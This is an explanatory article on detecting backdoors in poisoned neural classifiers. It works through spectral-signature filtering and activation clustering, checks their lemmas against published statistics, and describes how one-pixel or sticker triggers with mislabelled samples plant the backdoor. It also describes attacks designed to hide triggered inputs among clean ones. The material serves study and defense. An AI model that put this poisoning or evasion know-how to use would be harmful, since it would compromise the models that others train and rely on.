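# Do triggered inputs stand apart from clean ones in a backdoored network's last hidden layer?

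## Poisoned classifiers and the layer before the output

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives a wrong answer chosen by the attacker when an input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. Most of the research deals with image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the usual example, a classifier of US street signs that labels a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign has a certain sticker on it. The network lost less than 1% in accuracy on unmarked signs, so a customer who tested it on held-out pictures would have noticed nothing wrong.

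Gu and colleagues let the attacker control the whole training process, though they mostly relied on a poisoned training set. Much of the later work limits the attacker to poisoning the data. This narrower form of backdoor poisoning, called a poison-only attack, adds triggered and usually mislabelled examples to data on which somebody else will train. In a training-controlling attack, the adversary also sets the training objective or trains the model, and can therefore give the network properties that poisoned data alone may not produce.

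### A plane labelled "bird"

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs with ten classes and 5,000 training pictures in each. In one attack they took pictures of planes, recoloured one pixel in each, labelled them "bird" and added them to the training set. Plane is the source class, the true class of a triggered picture, and bird is the target class, the label that the trigger should produce. The altered planes are the poisoned samples, and the rest of the training set is clean.

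Papers report the poisoning rate as a share of either the target class or the whole training set. Adding 250 doctored plane pictures amounts to 5% of the 5,000 birds but 0.5% of the 50,000 pictures in the whole set. Tran and colleagues quote the first figure and many other papers the second, so a "0.5% attack" and a "5% attack" may be the same attack. The rate within the target class matters more for what follows, because the analysis usually takes one label at a time and looks for poisoned pictures among those that share it.

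The attack success rate is the share of triggered test pictures that the model assigns to the target class. In one of Tran and colleagues' experiments with bird as the target, 250 poisoned samples gave a success rate of 74.2%, and 500 gave 89.8%. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures was about 92.3% in both cases, compared with 92.67% for a network trained on clean data. The clean network classified only 1.2% of the same triggered pictures as birds, so the altered pixel has little effect without poisoned training data.

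Which triggered pictures are counted also matters. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) poisoned a traffic-sign dataset with 200 pictures, 0.5% of the total, all from one source class. The trained model assigned the target label to 99.6% of triggered signs from that class, but to only 54.6% of triggered signs from all classes combined.

### What the last layer ignores

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The feature extractor, which is nearly all of the network, turns a picture into a list of numbers called the penultimate-layer representation. A single linear layer then turns the list into one score per class, and the highest score decides the label. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) split their networks this way in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. The list has 64 numbers in ResNet-20 (the small network used for their main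 results), 512 in VGG-16 and 1,280 in MobileNet-V2. With these numbers as coordinates, each picture is a point in a space of that many dimensions. Latent separability means that poisoned and clean samples with the same label form distinguishable groups of points in that space.

Real birds and doctored planes can form separate groups in the last hidden layer even though the network classifies both as birds. Only one simple layer lies between this representation and the output, but that layer discards much of the information it receives. We can calculate how much with a little algebra.

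Write $h$ for the representation, $d$ for its length and $K$ for the number of classes. The scores are $z = Wh + b$, where $W$ holds one row of weights $w_i$ for each class, the same set-up that *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse* (2023) uses. A function named softmax then turns scores into probabilities: $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Add the same amount $c$ to every score, and a factor $e^c$ appears above and below the line and cancels. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) makes the point for a neuron that contributes equally to all classes: its effect on the output is zero. So the probabilities depend only on differences between scores, and $K$ scores have $K-1$ independent differences:

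$$z_i - z_K = (w_i - w_K)\cdot h + (b_i - b_K), \qquad i = 1, \dots, K-1.$$

Moving the representation by a vector $v$ leaves the output unchanged if $(w_i - w_K)\cdot v = 0$ for each of the $K-1$ rows. These are $K-1$ linear conditions on the $d$ entries of $v$, so at least $d-(K-1)$ independent directions have no effect on the output. With ten classes and a 64-dimensional layer, the output depends on at most nine directions, and at least 55 have no effect. That number is at least 503 for VGG-16 and at least 1,271 for MobileNet-V2.

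Suppose the last hidden layer has three dimensions and the network has two classes, bird and plane. The first coordinate is the bird score, the second is the plane score, and the third affects neither. A real bird at (5, 1, 0) is classified as "bird" with probability 0.98. A triggered plane at (8, 4, 9) gets the same probability because its scores also differ by 4, yet the two points are almost 10 units apart. To get the same label, a point only needs a higher bird score than plane score, so (3, 2, −40) is also classified as "bird", though with a lower probability.

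Training does not obviously close such gaps. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends on $h$ only through the probabilities, and its gradient with respect to $h$ is a weighted sum of the differences $w_i - w_K$. At any given moment, the loss therefore does not directly push $h$ along the ignored directions. Training can still affect representations along those directions indirectly, because the ignored directions change as the weights do and all pictures pass through the same earlier layers. The algebra allows poisoned planes to sit apart from birds but does not determine whether they do.

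The gap can also lie in directions the output uses. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) models a triggered picture's representation as the clean one plus a perturbation, $f(\hat{x}) = f(x) + \delta$. Suppose a clean picture of a plane scores 4 points higher for plane than for bird. To flip the label, $\delta$ has to shift the difference by more than 4 points toward bird, which requires movement in directions the output uses. If training makes the trigger shift it by 30 points, the triggered plane scores 26 points higher for bird than for plane, a far larger margin than any real bird has, and this overshoot can produce a gap.

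### Describing a cloud of points

The experiments on latent separability rely on a few statistical ideas, most of which can be introduced with five points on a line. Three of the points are clean images of birds, at 0, 1 and 2, and two are poisoned images of planes, at 8 and 9.

The mean is the average position, computed separately for each coordinate. The clean mean is 1 and the poisoned mean is 8.5. Their difference, 7.5, is the mean shift.

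Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. It is 0.67 for the three birds alone but 14 for all five points, whose mean is 4, so a small group far away inflates the variance of the whole set. Covariance measures how two coordinates vary together. It is positive when they rise together, as in (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), where it is 0.67, and negative when one falls as the other rises, as in (0, 2), (1, 1), (2, 0), where it is −0.67. The covariance matrix of a 64-number representation is a table of its 64 variances and 2,016 covariances.

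The principal direction of a cloud of points is the line along which the points vary most. For (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), it is the diagonal, with a variance of 1.33 along it and zero across it. Tran and colleagues based the first spectral detection method on the fact that a large enough mean shift changes the covariance and turns the principal direction towards the shift.

Clustering sorts points into groups without using labels. A common method, k-means, starts with guessed centres, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. If the centres for the five points start at 0 and 1, the first round puts 0 in one group and the other four points in the second, so the centres move to 0 and 5. In the second round, 1 and 2 join 0's group and the centres move to 1 and 8.5. The groups then stop changing, with birds and planes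 correctly separated.

Even without the two planes, k-means with two groups will still return two groups, for instance {0} and {1, 2}. Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, complained that such methods always produce the number of groups requested, whatever the data are like. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, had the same problem when they looked for traces of the source class in the last hidden layer, because k-means split every class in two, whether or not it was poisoned.

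Rousseeuw's remedy was a score for how well a point fits its group. Let $a$ be the point's average distance to the other members of its own group and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The silhouette of the point is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

It runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that the point is much closer to its own group than to the next, 0 means that it lies between them, and a negative value means that it would fit better on the other side. The silhouette score of a whole grouping is the average over its points. For the five points:

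| Point | Group | a | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | clean | 1.5 | 8.5 | 0.82 |
| 1 | clean | 1 | 7.5 | 0.87 |
| 2 | clean | 1.5 | 6.5 | 0.77 |
| 8 | poisoned | 1 | 7 | 0.86 |
| 9 | poisoned | 1 | 8 | 0.88 |

The average is 0.84. Move the planes to 0.5 and 1.5, in among the birds, and it drops to −0.30. The spurious split of the three birds into {0} and {1, 2} gets 0.17, if one follows Rousseeuw's convention that a point alone in its group scores 0. Real networks are messier than the toy. For six established attacks on CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues measured scores between 0.26 and 0.47. (Their main text gives the range of the score as 0 to 1, but the formula they use is Rousseeuw's and can go below zero.)

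A high average silhouette can also be misleading. Rousseeuw warns of this with an example of seven identical points and one distant outlier, which scores 0.88. Poisoned samples are few by design, so a class with one very unusual image and a class with a small poisoned group can have similar scores.

### Three things "separable" can mean

Papers use the word for at least three different findings, and a poisoned class can pass one test and fail another.

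The weakest evidence comes from plots that reduce the representations to two dimensions, where researchers look for two clusters. Tang and colleagues used the two leading principal directions, and Qi and colleagues used t-SNE, a method that tries to keep near neighbours close together. Qi and colleagues found visibly distinct groups for all six established attacks, but they had coloured the poisoned points red, which makes the groups easier to see. A two-dimensional plot can also hide a gap that exists in the other 62 dimensions.

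A defender has the harder task of finding the groups without knowing which samples are poisoned. Whether this works depends on the method. On two of those same six attacks, Chen and colleagues' activation clustering removed none of the poisoned samples, while SPECTRE, a later statistical method, removed 96.4% in one case and all of them in the other.

Unlike the blind test, the third test uses knowledge of which samples are poisoned to fit the flat boundary that best divides them from the clean ones. Qi and colleagues did this with a support vector machine. A class can pass this test and fail the blind one. For example, suppose the clean points are at (0, 0) and (10, 0) and the poisoned points are at (0, 1) and (10, 1). A horizontal line at height 0.5 divides them perfectly, but the two tightest groups are the left pair and the right pair, each half clean and half poisoned, and the silhouette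 score of the true grouping is −0.45. A fitted boundary can also overstate the separation. In 64 dimensions, a flat boundary can divide any 65 points, however they are labeled, barring coincidental alignments. In MobileNet-V2's 1,280 dimensions, it can divide any 1,281. The boundary may therefore be little evidence about the backdoor unless it also separates samples that were not used to fit it.

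### Is the gap necessary?

Tran and colleagues thought that the trace they had found created "a certain barrier" for anyone designing a backdoor. They argued that an attacker would have to rule out the trace or show that ordinary training never creates it. Four years later, Qi and colleagues asked whether the separation is unavoidable. It could be something that any working backdoor must leave in the representation. It could be a by-product that networks usually produce by default but that an attacker can suppress, with some trade-off. Or it could result from how researchers set up their attacks and training, including the labels, the number of training rounds and the trigger, in which case it would come and go with those choices.

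The ignored directions allow a gap between triggered and clean inputs but don't guarantee one. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes a family of attacks that aim to make triggered inputs collapse into the target class's distribution, where clustering struggles to tell them apart. A missing gap in the last hidden layer doesn't rule out one elsewhere, though. According to *Kill it with FIRE* (2026), which cites earlier work by Jebreel and colleagues, the difference between clean and poisoned samples can be largest in a layer well before the last. Tran and colleagues had the most success with a layer slightly before the end of their network, while Chen and colleagues got better detection on handwritten digits from the last hidden layer alone.

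A single working backdoor would refute the claim that separation is necessary if its samples could not be separated from the target class in any of the three senses, including by a boundary fitted with full knowledge. Testing whether the gap is a by-product or an effect of the set-up takes a different kind of experiment, in which the researcher changes the labels, the training or the poisoned data while keeping the backdoor working, and checks whether the gap changes.

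## Spectral signatures: a shift in the mean shows in the covariance

Tran and colleagues thought they had found a statistical barrier to backdoor attacks. When the poisoned samples in a class have a different mean from the clean ones, the class has extra spread along the line joining the two means, and a defender can look for that spread without knowing which samples are poisoned.

The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of how to estimate quantities such as an average when someone may have tampered with part of the data. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), which Tran and colleagues build on, uses it to repair an average. Each eigenvalue of a covariance matrix is the variance along one of its principal directions. If the largest eigenvalue exceeds what clean data would produce, many corrupted points lie far from the mean along the matching direction. The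 survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) explains that a small fraction of points can raise the variance that much only by lying far out, so most of the extreme points in that direction are outliers.

Robust statisticians filter repeatedly and stop when no direction has suspicious variance. To do this, they need to know what covariance to expect from clean data, but nobody knows in advance what covariance a class of bird pictures should have inside a neural network. Tran and colleagues instead filter once, deleting a fixed number of samples.

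### From representations to outlier scores

Their algorithm runs as follows.

1. Train a network on the whole training set, poisoned samples included.
2. Take all pictures that share a label and record the representation of each at a chosen layer.
3. Compute the average representation and subtract it from each one.
4. Stack the centred representations as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector $v$. This is the unit vector along the principal direction of the class.
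5. Give picture $i$ the outlier score $\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$, where $r_i$ is its representation and $\bar r$ the average.
6. Delete the pictures with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned samples the defender expects. Do this for every label.
7. Train a new network from scratch on what remains.

Step 5 squares the projection because a singular vector has no natural orientation. Since $v$ and $-v$ serve equally well, poisoned samples may have large positive or large negative projections. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for models that many parties train jointly, uses the spectral score but keeps the sign and flags samples well above the mean. That works only if $v$ happens to point towards the poisoned group.

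Step 6 deletes many clean pictures. A defender who expects 250 poisoned pictures deletes 375 per label, and must do so for all ten CIFAR-10 labels because the target class is unknown. This removes 3,750 of the 50,250 pictures, and at most 250 of those removed are poisoned. The defender must also supply the expected number of poisoned pictures, and too low a guess leaves some of them behind.

Tran and colleagues used the output of the fourteenth of fifteen residual units in a ResNet, which is not strictly the penultimate-layer representation. Residual units are small blocks that each add a correction to their input. The fifteenth unit has its own non-linear steps and comes before the final linear layer, so the algebra of ignored directions does not apply directly to the fourteenth unit's output. They chose this layer because the method worked best there, but a real defender could not run that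 test. The method also removed the backdoor at many of the other late layers.

### What a shift adds to the covariance

Let $\varepsilon$ be the fraction of samples with the target label that are poisoned. Within this class, the clean samples have mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$, and the poisoned samples have mean $\mu_p$ and covariance $\Sigma_p$. The mean shift is $\Delta = \mu_p - \mu_c$, so the mean of the whole class is $\mu = \mu_c + \varepsilon\Delta$. Relative to $\mu$, the clean mean is offset by $-\varepsilon\Delta$ and the poisoned mean by $(1-\varepsilon)\Delta$.

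Measured around $\mu$ instead of their own mean, the clean samples have covariance $\Sigma_c + \varepsilon^2\Delta\Delta^\top$ and the poisoned ones $\Sigma_p + (1-\varepsilon)^2\Delta\Delta^\top$. Weighting the two by $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ gives the covariance of the class:

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_c + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_p + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top .$$

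The last term, the attack's signature, adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(u\cdot\Delta)^2$ along a unit direction $u$. This variance is greatest along the shift $\Delta$ and zero at right angles to it.

The formula holds for the five points from the previous section. Birds at 0, 1 and 2 have variance 0.67, planes at 8 and 9 have variance 0.25, the shift between their means is 7.5, and the poisoned share is 0.4. The three terms are 0.4, 0.1 and 13.5, which add up to the variance of 14 found there.

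These scores don't separate the birds from the planes in the five-point example, however. The mean is 4, so the bird at 0 gets a score of 16, the same as the plane at 8. The planes make up so much of the class that they pull its mean to the midpoint between those two points. If each bird is replaced with ten identical birds, the mean falls to 1.47, no bird scores above 2.2, and the planes score 43 and 57. The method depends on the poisoned samples being a small minority.

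### How large a shift is large enough

Tran and colleagues call the two groups $\varepsilon$-spectrally separable if there is a threshold $t$ such that, measured along $v$ from the class mean, fewer than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean samples lie farther out than $t$ and fewer than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned samples lie closer in. This definition does not ensure that deleting the top scores removes every poisoned sample, although they say it essentially guarantees this. With 500 poisoned samples among 5,500, it permits 454 clean samples beyond the threshold. If those had the highest scores, deleting the top 750 samples would remove only 296 poisoned ones.

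Their main lemma gives a condition under which separability holds. If neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, it is enough that

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The proof begins by showing that $v$ has to lean towards the shift. Along $\Delta$ the class has a variance of at least $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$. The top direction has at least as much, and by the covariance formula it has at most $\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(v\cdot\Delta)^2$. Rearranging,

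$$(v\cdot\Delta)^2 \ge \|\Delta\|^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)} .$$

Under the condition of the lemma, and with $\varepsilon$ below one half, the right-hand side is at least two thirds of $\|\Delta\|^2$, hence at least $4\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. (The intermediate lemma in print claims only $2\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, which would be too little for the next step, but its proof delivers the 4.)

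By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share $1/k^2$ of the points in any distribution with finite variance lie more than $k$ standard deviations from the mean. If each group's mean is $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ standard deviations from the threshold, on its own side, then at most a share $\varepsilon$ of its points fall on the wrong side. The two means are then $2\sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon$ apart along $v$, and the square of that distance is $4\sigma^2/\varepsilon$.

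The printed proof omits a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$. Scores measure distance from the class mean, which lies between the clean and poisoned averages, so the distances of those averages from it differ by only $1-2\varepsilon$ times the gap between them. With that factor restored, the constant 6 still suffices at 5% poisoning, but at 10% the same argument needs about 7.4. Tran and colleagues say they made no effort to optimise the constants. Their finite-sample version uses 10 in place of 6 and needs a number of samples that grows with the dimension of the representation.

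Rare poison has to lie much farther away, as the lemma's condition shows at three rates:

| Poisoned share of the class | Variance added along the shift | Squared shift needed | Shift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.090 × squared shift | 60 σ² | 7.7 σ |
| 5% | 0.048 × squared shift | 120 σ² | 11.0 σ |
| 3% | 0.029 × squared shift | 200 σ² | 14.1 σ |

### Checking the lemma against a trained network

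Tran and colleagues do not check whether the representations they measured meet the condition, but they report enough statistics to do so. The calculations below use those statistics and do not appear in the paper.

For two attacks, planes labelled "bird" and cars labelled "cat", the paper reports how far the class mean moved when the poisoned pictures were added, and the three largest singular values with and without those pictures. Squaring a singular value of the centred matrix and dividing by the number of pictures gives a variance.

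Their table doesn't give the number of poisoned pictures, but the caption of an accompanying plot gives 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned, and they mention elsewhere that these two attacks needed 10% poisoning to work. There can't have been only 250 poisoned planes, because the shift term alone would then be 767, more than the 496 that the class would have along its top direction.

It is also unclear which matrix the singular values belong to, since the caption names the covariance matrix and the text names the centred representations. The centred matrix fits the numbers better. The two largest values for the birds alone, 1,194 and 1,116, barely change when the planes are added. They become the second and third values, 1,207 and 1,130, below a new top value of 1,613, as happens when new rows mostly point in a new direction. A covariance matrix averages over the samples, so the old values would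 have shrunk by about a tenth unless the planes had made up the difference.

The poisoned share is 500 out of 5,500, or one eleventh, so the mean shift is eleven times the distance the class mean moved.

| | Planes as birds | Cars as cats |
|---|---|---|
| Distance the class mean moved | 6.19 | 7.34 |
| Mean shift | 68 | 81 |
| Largest variance, clean pictures only | 285 | 207 |
| Shift needed under the lemma | 137 | 117 |
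| Largest variance, poisoned pictures included | 473 | 645 |
| Variance due to the shift term | 384 | 539 |

The shift is half of what the lemma requires in the bird attack and about two thirds in the cat attack, but the method worked on both classes. The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and two of its worst-case assumptions are much too pessimistic for these data.

The lemma is loose partly because it uses a single $\sigma^2$ for all directions. The birds' largest variance along any direction is 285, but only their variance along the shift can blur the boundary with the planes. According to the table, the variance of the whole class is at most 473 along any direction. The separation between birds and planes accounts for 384 of that along the shift, so the clean birds' variance there is at most 99. The planes therefore lie at least 6.9 clean standard deviations from the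 birds. Even with 99 in place of 285, though, the lemma would require a shift of 81, which is still larger than the actual shift.

Chebyshev's inequality accounts for the rest, because it has to hold for every distribution with a given variance. To guarantee that no more than one point in eleven falls outside, the inequality requires a margin of 3.3 standard deviations, whereas a Gaussian needs only 1.7. More generally, according to the University of Washington's lecture notes on robust statistics, *Spectral signatures and efficient certifiability* (2025), when a few outliers move the mean of well-behaved data, they necessarily enlarge some eigenvalue of its higher moments too. How far they can move the mean undetected depends on what is assumed about the data. If only the variance is bounded, they can move it by order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ standard deviations. For Gaussian data, a later lecture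 in the course reduces this to order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the corresponding shifts of the poisoned group, which at 3% poisoning are about 5.8 and 1.9 standard deviations, up to constant factors. A network's representations are not guaranteed to be close to Gaussian, but they would have to be quite badly behaved to reach Chebyshev's limit.

Judging by the numbers for birds, the method would probably start to fail if there were fewer planes. If the shift stayed at 68, the variance along it would drop below the birds' own 285 somewhere between about 210 and 330 planes. With fewer planes than that, $v$ would follow an ordinary difference among birds, and the scores would carry little information about the trigger.

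### What the filter caught

Tran and colleagues tried 18 attacks on the ResNet, each with 250 and with 500 poisoned pictures. A single pass removed every poisoned picture in 20 of the 36 runs and left between 1 and 57 in the others. After retraining, the attack success rate was at most 1.5 percentage points above the rate for a network trained only on clean data, and accuracy on clean test pictures stayed between 92.2% and 93.0%.

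The filter did worst on the weakest backdoor, the bird attack with a success rate of 74.2%, where it missed 57 of the 250 poisoned pictures. Across the six runs with 250 poisoned pictures and a success rate below 90%, it missed 113 pictures in total. Across the twelve with a higher rate, it missed 3. On a second architecture, VGG, Tran and colleagues used 500 poisoned pictures throughout because 250 often failed to install the backdoor. There the filter missed 23, 12 and 9 pictures in the three attacks below 90%, and no more than 2 in any other attack. At least among attacks as simple as these, triggered pictures stood apart more clearly when the network had learned the trigger better.

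The 57 pictures that the filter missed did little harm. They made up about 1% of the class, and the retrained network assigned the target label to 2.0% of triggered test pictures, against 1.2% for a clean network. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to models that summarise computer code and found that the share of poisoned samples a filter catches can be a poor guide to whether the backdoor survives. The rank correlation between that share and protection after retraining was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that was clean.

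Le and colleagues also varied the number of top singular vectors used for scoring. At 1% poisoning, the attack success rate after retraining averaged 10.8% with ten or more vectors, compared with 97.8% with one to three. This is consistent with the size of the shift term, which at 1% adds only about a hundredth of the squared shift to the variance. Several directions of natural variation can therefore outrank the shift, and a score based on more directions still picks it up. The comparison somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Le and colleagues always deleted 10% or 15% of the data, at least ten times the 1% that was poisoned. At 5% and 10% poisoning, the attack success rate stayed between 76% and 92% on average however many vectors they used. The shift term cannot explain this failure, because it grows with the poisoning rate.

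According to *SPECTRE* (2021), which presents a successor to the method, the original works with at least 512 poisoned samples. Tran and colleagues' results with 250 were mostly better than this threshold would suggest, so the number needed evidently depends on the attack.

The method can also fail when too much of the training set is poisoned. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), from the same laboratory, re-implemented it on a smaller ResNet and measured how often the retrained network classified triggered pictures correctly. In two attacks with mislabelled pictures making up 1.5% of the training set, the filter raised this accuracy from 20% to 31% and from 50% to 78%. In two attacks at 5%, accuracy went from 13% to 14% and from 11% to 13%, while a clean network's accuracy would be about 86%. If all the poisoned pictures carry one label, 5% of CIFAR-10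 is 2,500 pictures, about a third of that class. The class mean then lies well away from the clean average, as with the five points on a line, which may partly explain the failure. The filter did much better against four attacks in which the triggered pictures kept their true label, restoring accuracy to between 72% and 86%.

### Outliers that nobody planted

The lemma applies to any minority whose average lies far from the majority's, not only to triggered inputs. A clean class can contain such a minority. For example, a few dozen penguins in a class of birds would be one if the network represented penguins very differently from the other birds.

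To test how much natural variety the method tolerates, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and poisoned it with triggered cars. The filter removed every poisoned picture in all eight runs. When they reversed the attack and labelled triggered pets as cars, it missed at most 6.

Two NeurIPS reviewers of Tran and colleagues' paper raised the problem of natural subgroups, and the reply did not satisfy one of them. This reviewer accepted that a class of dogs has high variance but denied that chihuahuas are outliers in it, because other breeds fill the space between them and Great Danes. The reviewer thought nobody had yet tested the algorithm on benign outliers or on a class with sharply distinct subgroups. The pets experiment only partly answers this objection. Cats and dogs contribute equally to the merged class, so neither is a small, distant minority, and because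 they share a label, training doesn't reward the network for separating them.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on the dataset. Step 6 deletes the most unusual pictures from all ten classes, nine of which are clean. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not drop, but a dataset could easily lose a rare subgroup with little change in overall accuracy.

Khaddaj and colleagues took the objection further. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and left the labels unchanged. The trained network then tended to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a network classify it as "tennis ball", even when no one had tampered with the training data. A defender who has only the dataset cannot tell whether the hats were planted or occurred naturally. Khaddaj and colleagues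 conclude that every defence must assume something about the data or the attack, and they list latent separability as one such assumption. An attacker who knows of this assumption can try to break it, and later work tried this with poisoned data built to mix with the target class.

### Does training make the trigger stand out?

Tran and colleagues attribute the mean shift to how strongly the network learns to respond to the trigger. In the poisoned training set, the trigger by itself predicts the target label. Everything else in a poisoned picture of a plane indicates "plane", so the network can fit the false label only by giving the trigger a lot of weight. It does this through features that respond strongly to the trigger, and because all the poisoned pictures share the trigger, these features shift the pictures' average in the same direction. *SCRUB-FL* restates the account in terms of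 alignment: as a model learns the link between trigger and label, poisoned samples come to resemble one another more than they resemble clean samples of the class.

The main evidence that the network magnifies the trigger is that the method fails on raw pixels. Tran and colleagues found no usable signal there, even without the random flips and shifts that would have moved the trigger around. A rough calculation shows how weak the trigger is at that stage. If we treat a CIFAR-10 picture as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, recolouring one pixel changes three of them and moves the picture a Euclidean distance of at most about 1.7, while brightening the whole picture by 0.1 moves it 5.5. The poisoned pictures stood clearly apart in the late layers, so the network had magnified the difference by then.

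The direction of the shift matters as well as its size. Two simpler scores, the length of the representation and its projection onto a random direction, did not separate the groups well, though length separated them partially. Length does poorly because the shift is almost at right angles to the class mean. In the printed statistics, adding the planes to the birds moved the mean by 6.19 but changed its length only from 78.75 to 78.86. By the same arithmetic, the average plane representation has a length of about 103, against 79 for birds, a difference of only 24 although the two averages are 68 apart.

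Khaddaj and colleagues later measured trigger strength more directly. They trained 100,000 networks on random halves of a poisoned copy of CIFAR-10 and recorded, for each triggered picture, the margin by which the score of its assigned label beat the next highest. The margin grew steadily with the number of other triggered pictures in the training half, while the margins of clean pictures did not change. This supports the premise that networks learn triggers as strong features, but it concerns the output and does not show that triggered and clean inputs must separate in a late layer.

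One reviewer found the amplification in higher layers the paper's most interesting result, and asked how it would change with the number of filters or if the network were distilled into a much smaller one. The published experiments compare two architectures but do not vary the size of either.

It is also unclear how much of the shift comes from the trigger. In each attack, all the poisoned pictures came from the same source class. The 500 planes differ from the birds both in having a recoloured pixel and in being pictures of planes, and the shift of 68 between the two averages includes both differences. Measuring the same network's representations of untouched planes and triggered birds would separate the two contributions, but Tran and colleagues do not report this.

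## Activation clustering: traces of the original class

Tran and colleagues explained the distance between triggered planes and real birds by the network's strong response to the trigger. In the same year, Chen and colleagues argued that the distance arises because a triggered plane keeps the features of a plane inside the network, and a network that classifies ordinary pictures well has to represent planes and birds differently. They built a defence on this idea, activation clustering, and tested it on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews.

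### Two groups per label

Chen and colleagues added a mark to some pictures of every digit in MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale pictures, and labelled them as the next digit, so that marked 3s became "4" and marked 9s became "0". All ten classes therefore held poisoned samples. In the LISA traffic sign dataset, they labelled stop signs bearing a sticker as speed limits. They also added a signature to positive reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and labelled them negative.

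The defence has five steps.

1. Train a network on the whole training set, poisoned samples included.
2. Record the activations of the last hidden layer for every training sample and sort them by label.
3. Within each label, reduce the activations to ten numbers per sample with independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently of one another.
4. Split the samples of each label into two clusters with k-means.
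5. Decide whether one of the two clusters is poisoned.

Step 3 is needed because distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows, since near and far points end up almost equally far away. Independent components worked better than principal components, and using six or fourteen independent components gave about the same results as using ten.

With 10% of each digit class poisoned, clustering the activations correctly sorted 99.97% of the pictures into clean and poisoned. The same procedure on raw pixels sorted 58.6% correctly, below the roughly 90% that one would get by calling every picture clean. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged pictures that are poisoned with the share of poisoned pictures flagged, was 99.96% for activations and 15.8% for raw pixels. Activation clustering made no mistakes on the traffic signs or the reviews.

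Clustering raw pixels worked much better, however, when a third of each class was poisoned, with accuracy rising to 90.8% and the F1 score to 86.4%. Marked 5s among the 6s are still pictures of 5s, and when there are enough of them, k-means can separate them from the 6s without any network. Activation clustering therefore partly detects that the class contains the wrong digits.

The digit experiment also suits the theory unusually well. The attacker's target label for a marked picture depends on which digit it shows, so the network must keep information about the original digit for the backdoor to work. When all triggered pictures go to a single label, the network could respond to the trigger alone.

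### Finding the poisoned half

Since k-means returns two clusters for every class, Chen and colleagues tried three ways of judging whether a cluster is poisoned. The most laborious, exclusionary reclassification, trains a new network without one of the clusters and uses it to classify the omitted samples. The score is the number of these samples that the network assigns to their given label, divided by the number it assigns to the most common other label. A score below 1 marks the cluster as poisoned, and that other label is probably its source class.

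Comparing the sizes of the clusters takes less computation. Poisoned samples almost always landed together in one cluster, so its size should match the poisoned share, while clean classes tended to split into clusters of more equal size. The silhouette score takes the least computation of the alternatives to reclassification that ignore size, and it should be higher when the class has two groups. The results for ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version, were as follows.

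| Class | Smaller cluster, poisoned | Smaller cluster, clean | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15% | 47% | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Digit 1 | 15% | 42% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Digit 2 | 15% | 43% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Digit 3 | 15% | 44% | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Digit 4 | 15% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Digit 5 | 15% | 37% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Digits 7, 8 and 9 merged | 15% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
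| Speed limit signs | 15% | 37% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Warning signs | 29% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Negative reviews | 9% | 44% | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Reclassification made no errors here. Every poisoned cluster scored 0.13 or less and every clean one 3.5 or more. The printed scores do not follow exactly from the printed percentages, but none is near the threshold. In nine of the ten poisoned classes, the new network assigned between 90% and 99% of the removed samples to their source class. In the speed limit class, it classified only 45% of the removed pictures as stop signs, though it classified none as speed limits.

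These figures show that a network trained without the poisoned pictures still represents them like pictures from their source class. The theory requires the backdoored network to do the same, which the figures don't show.

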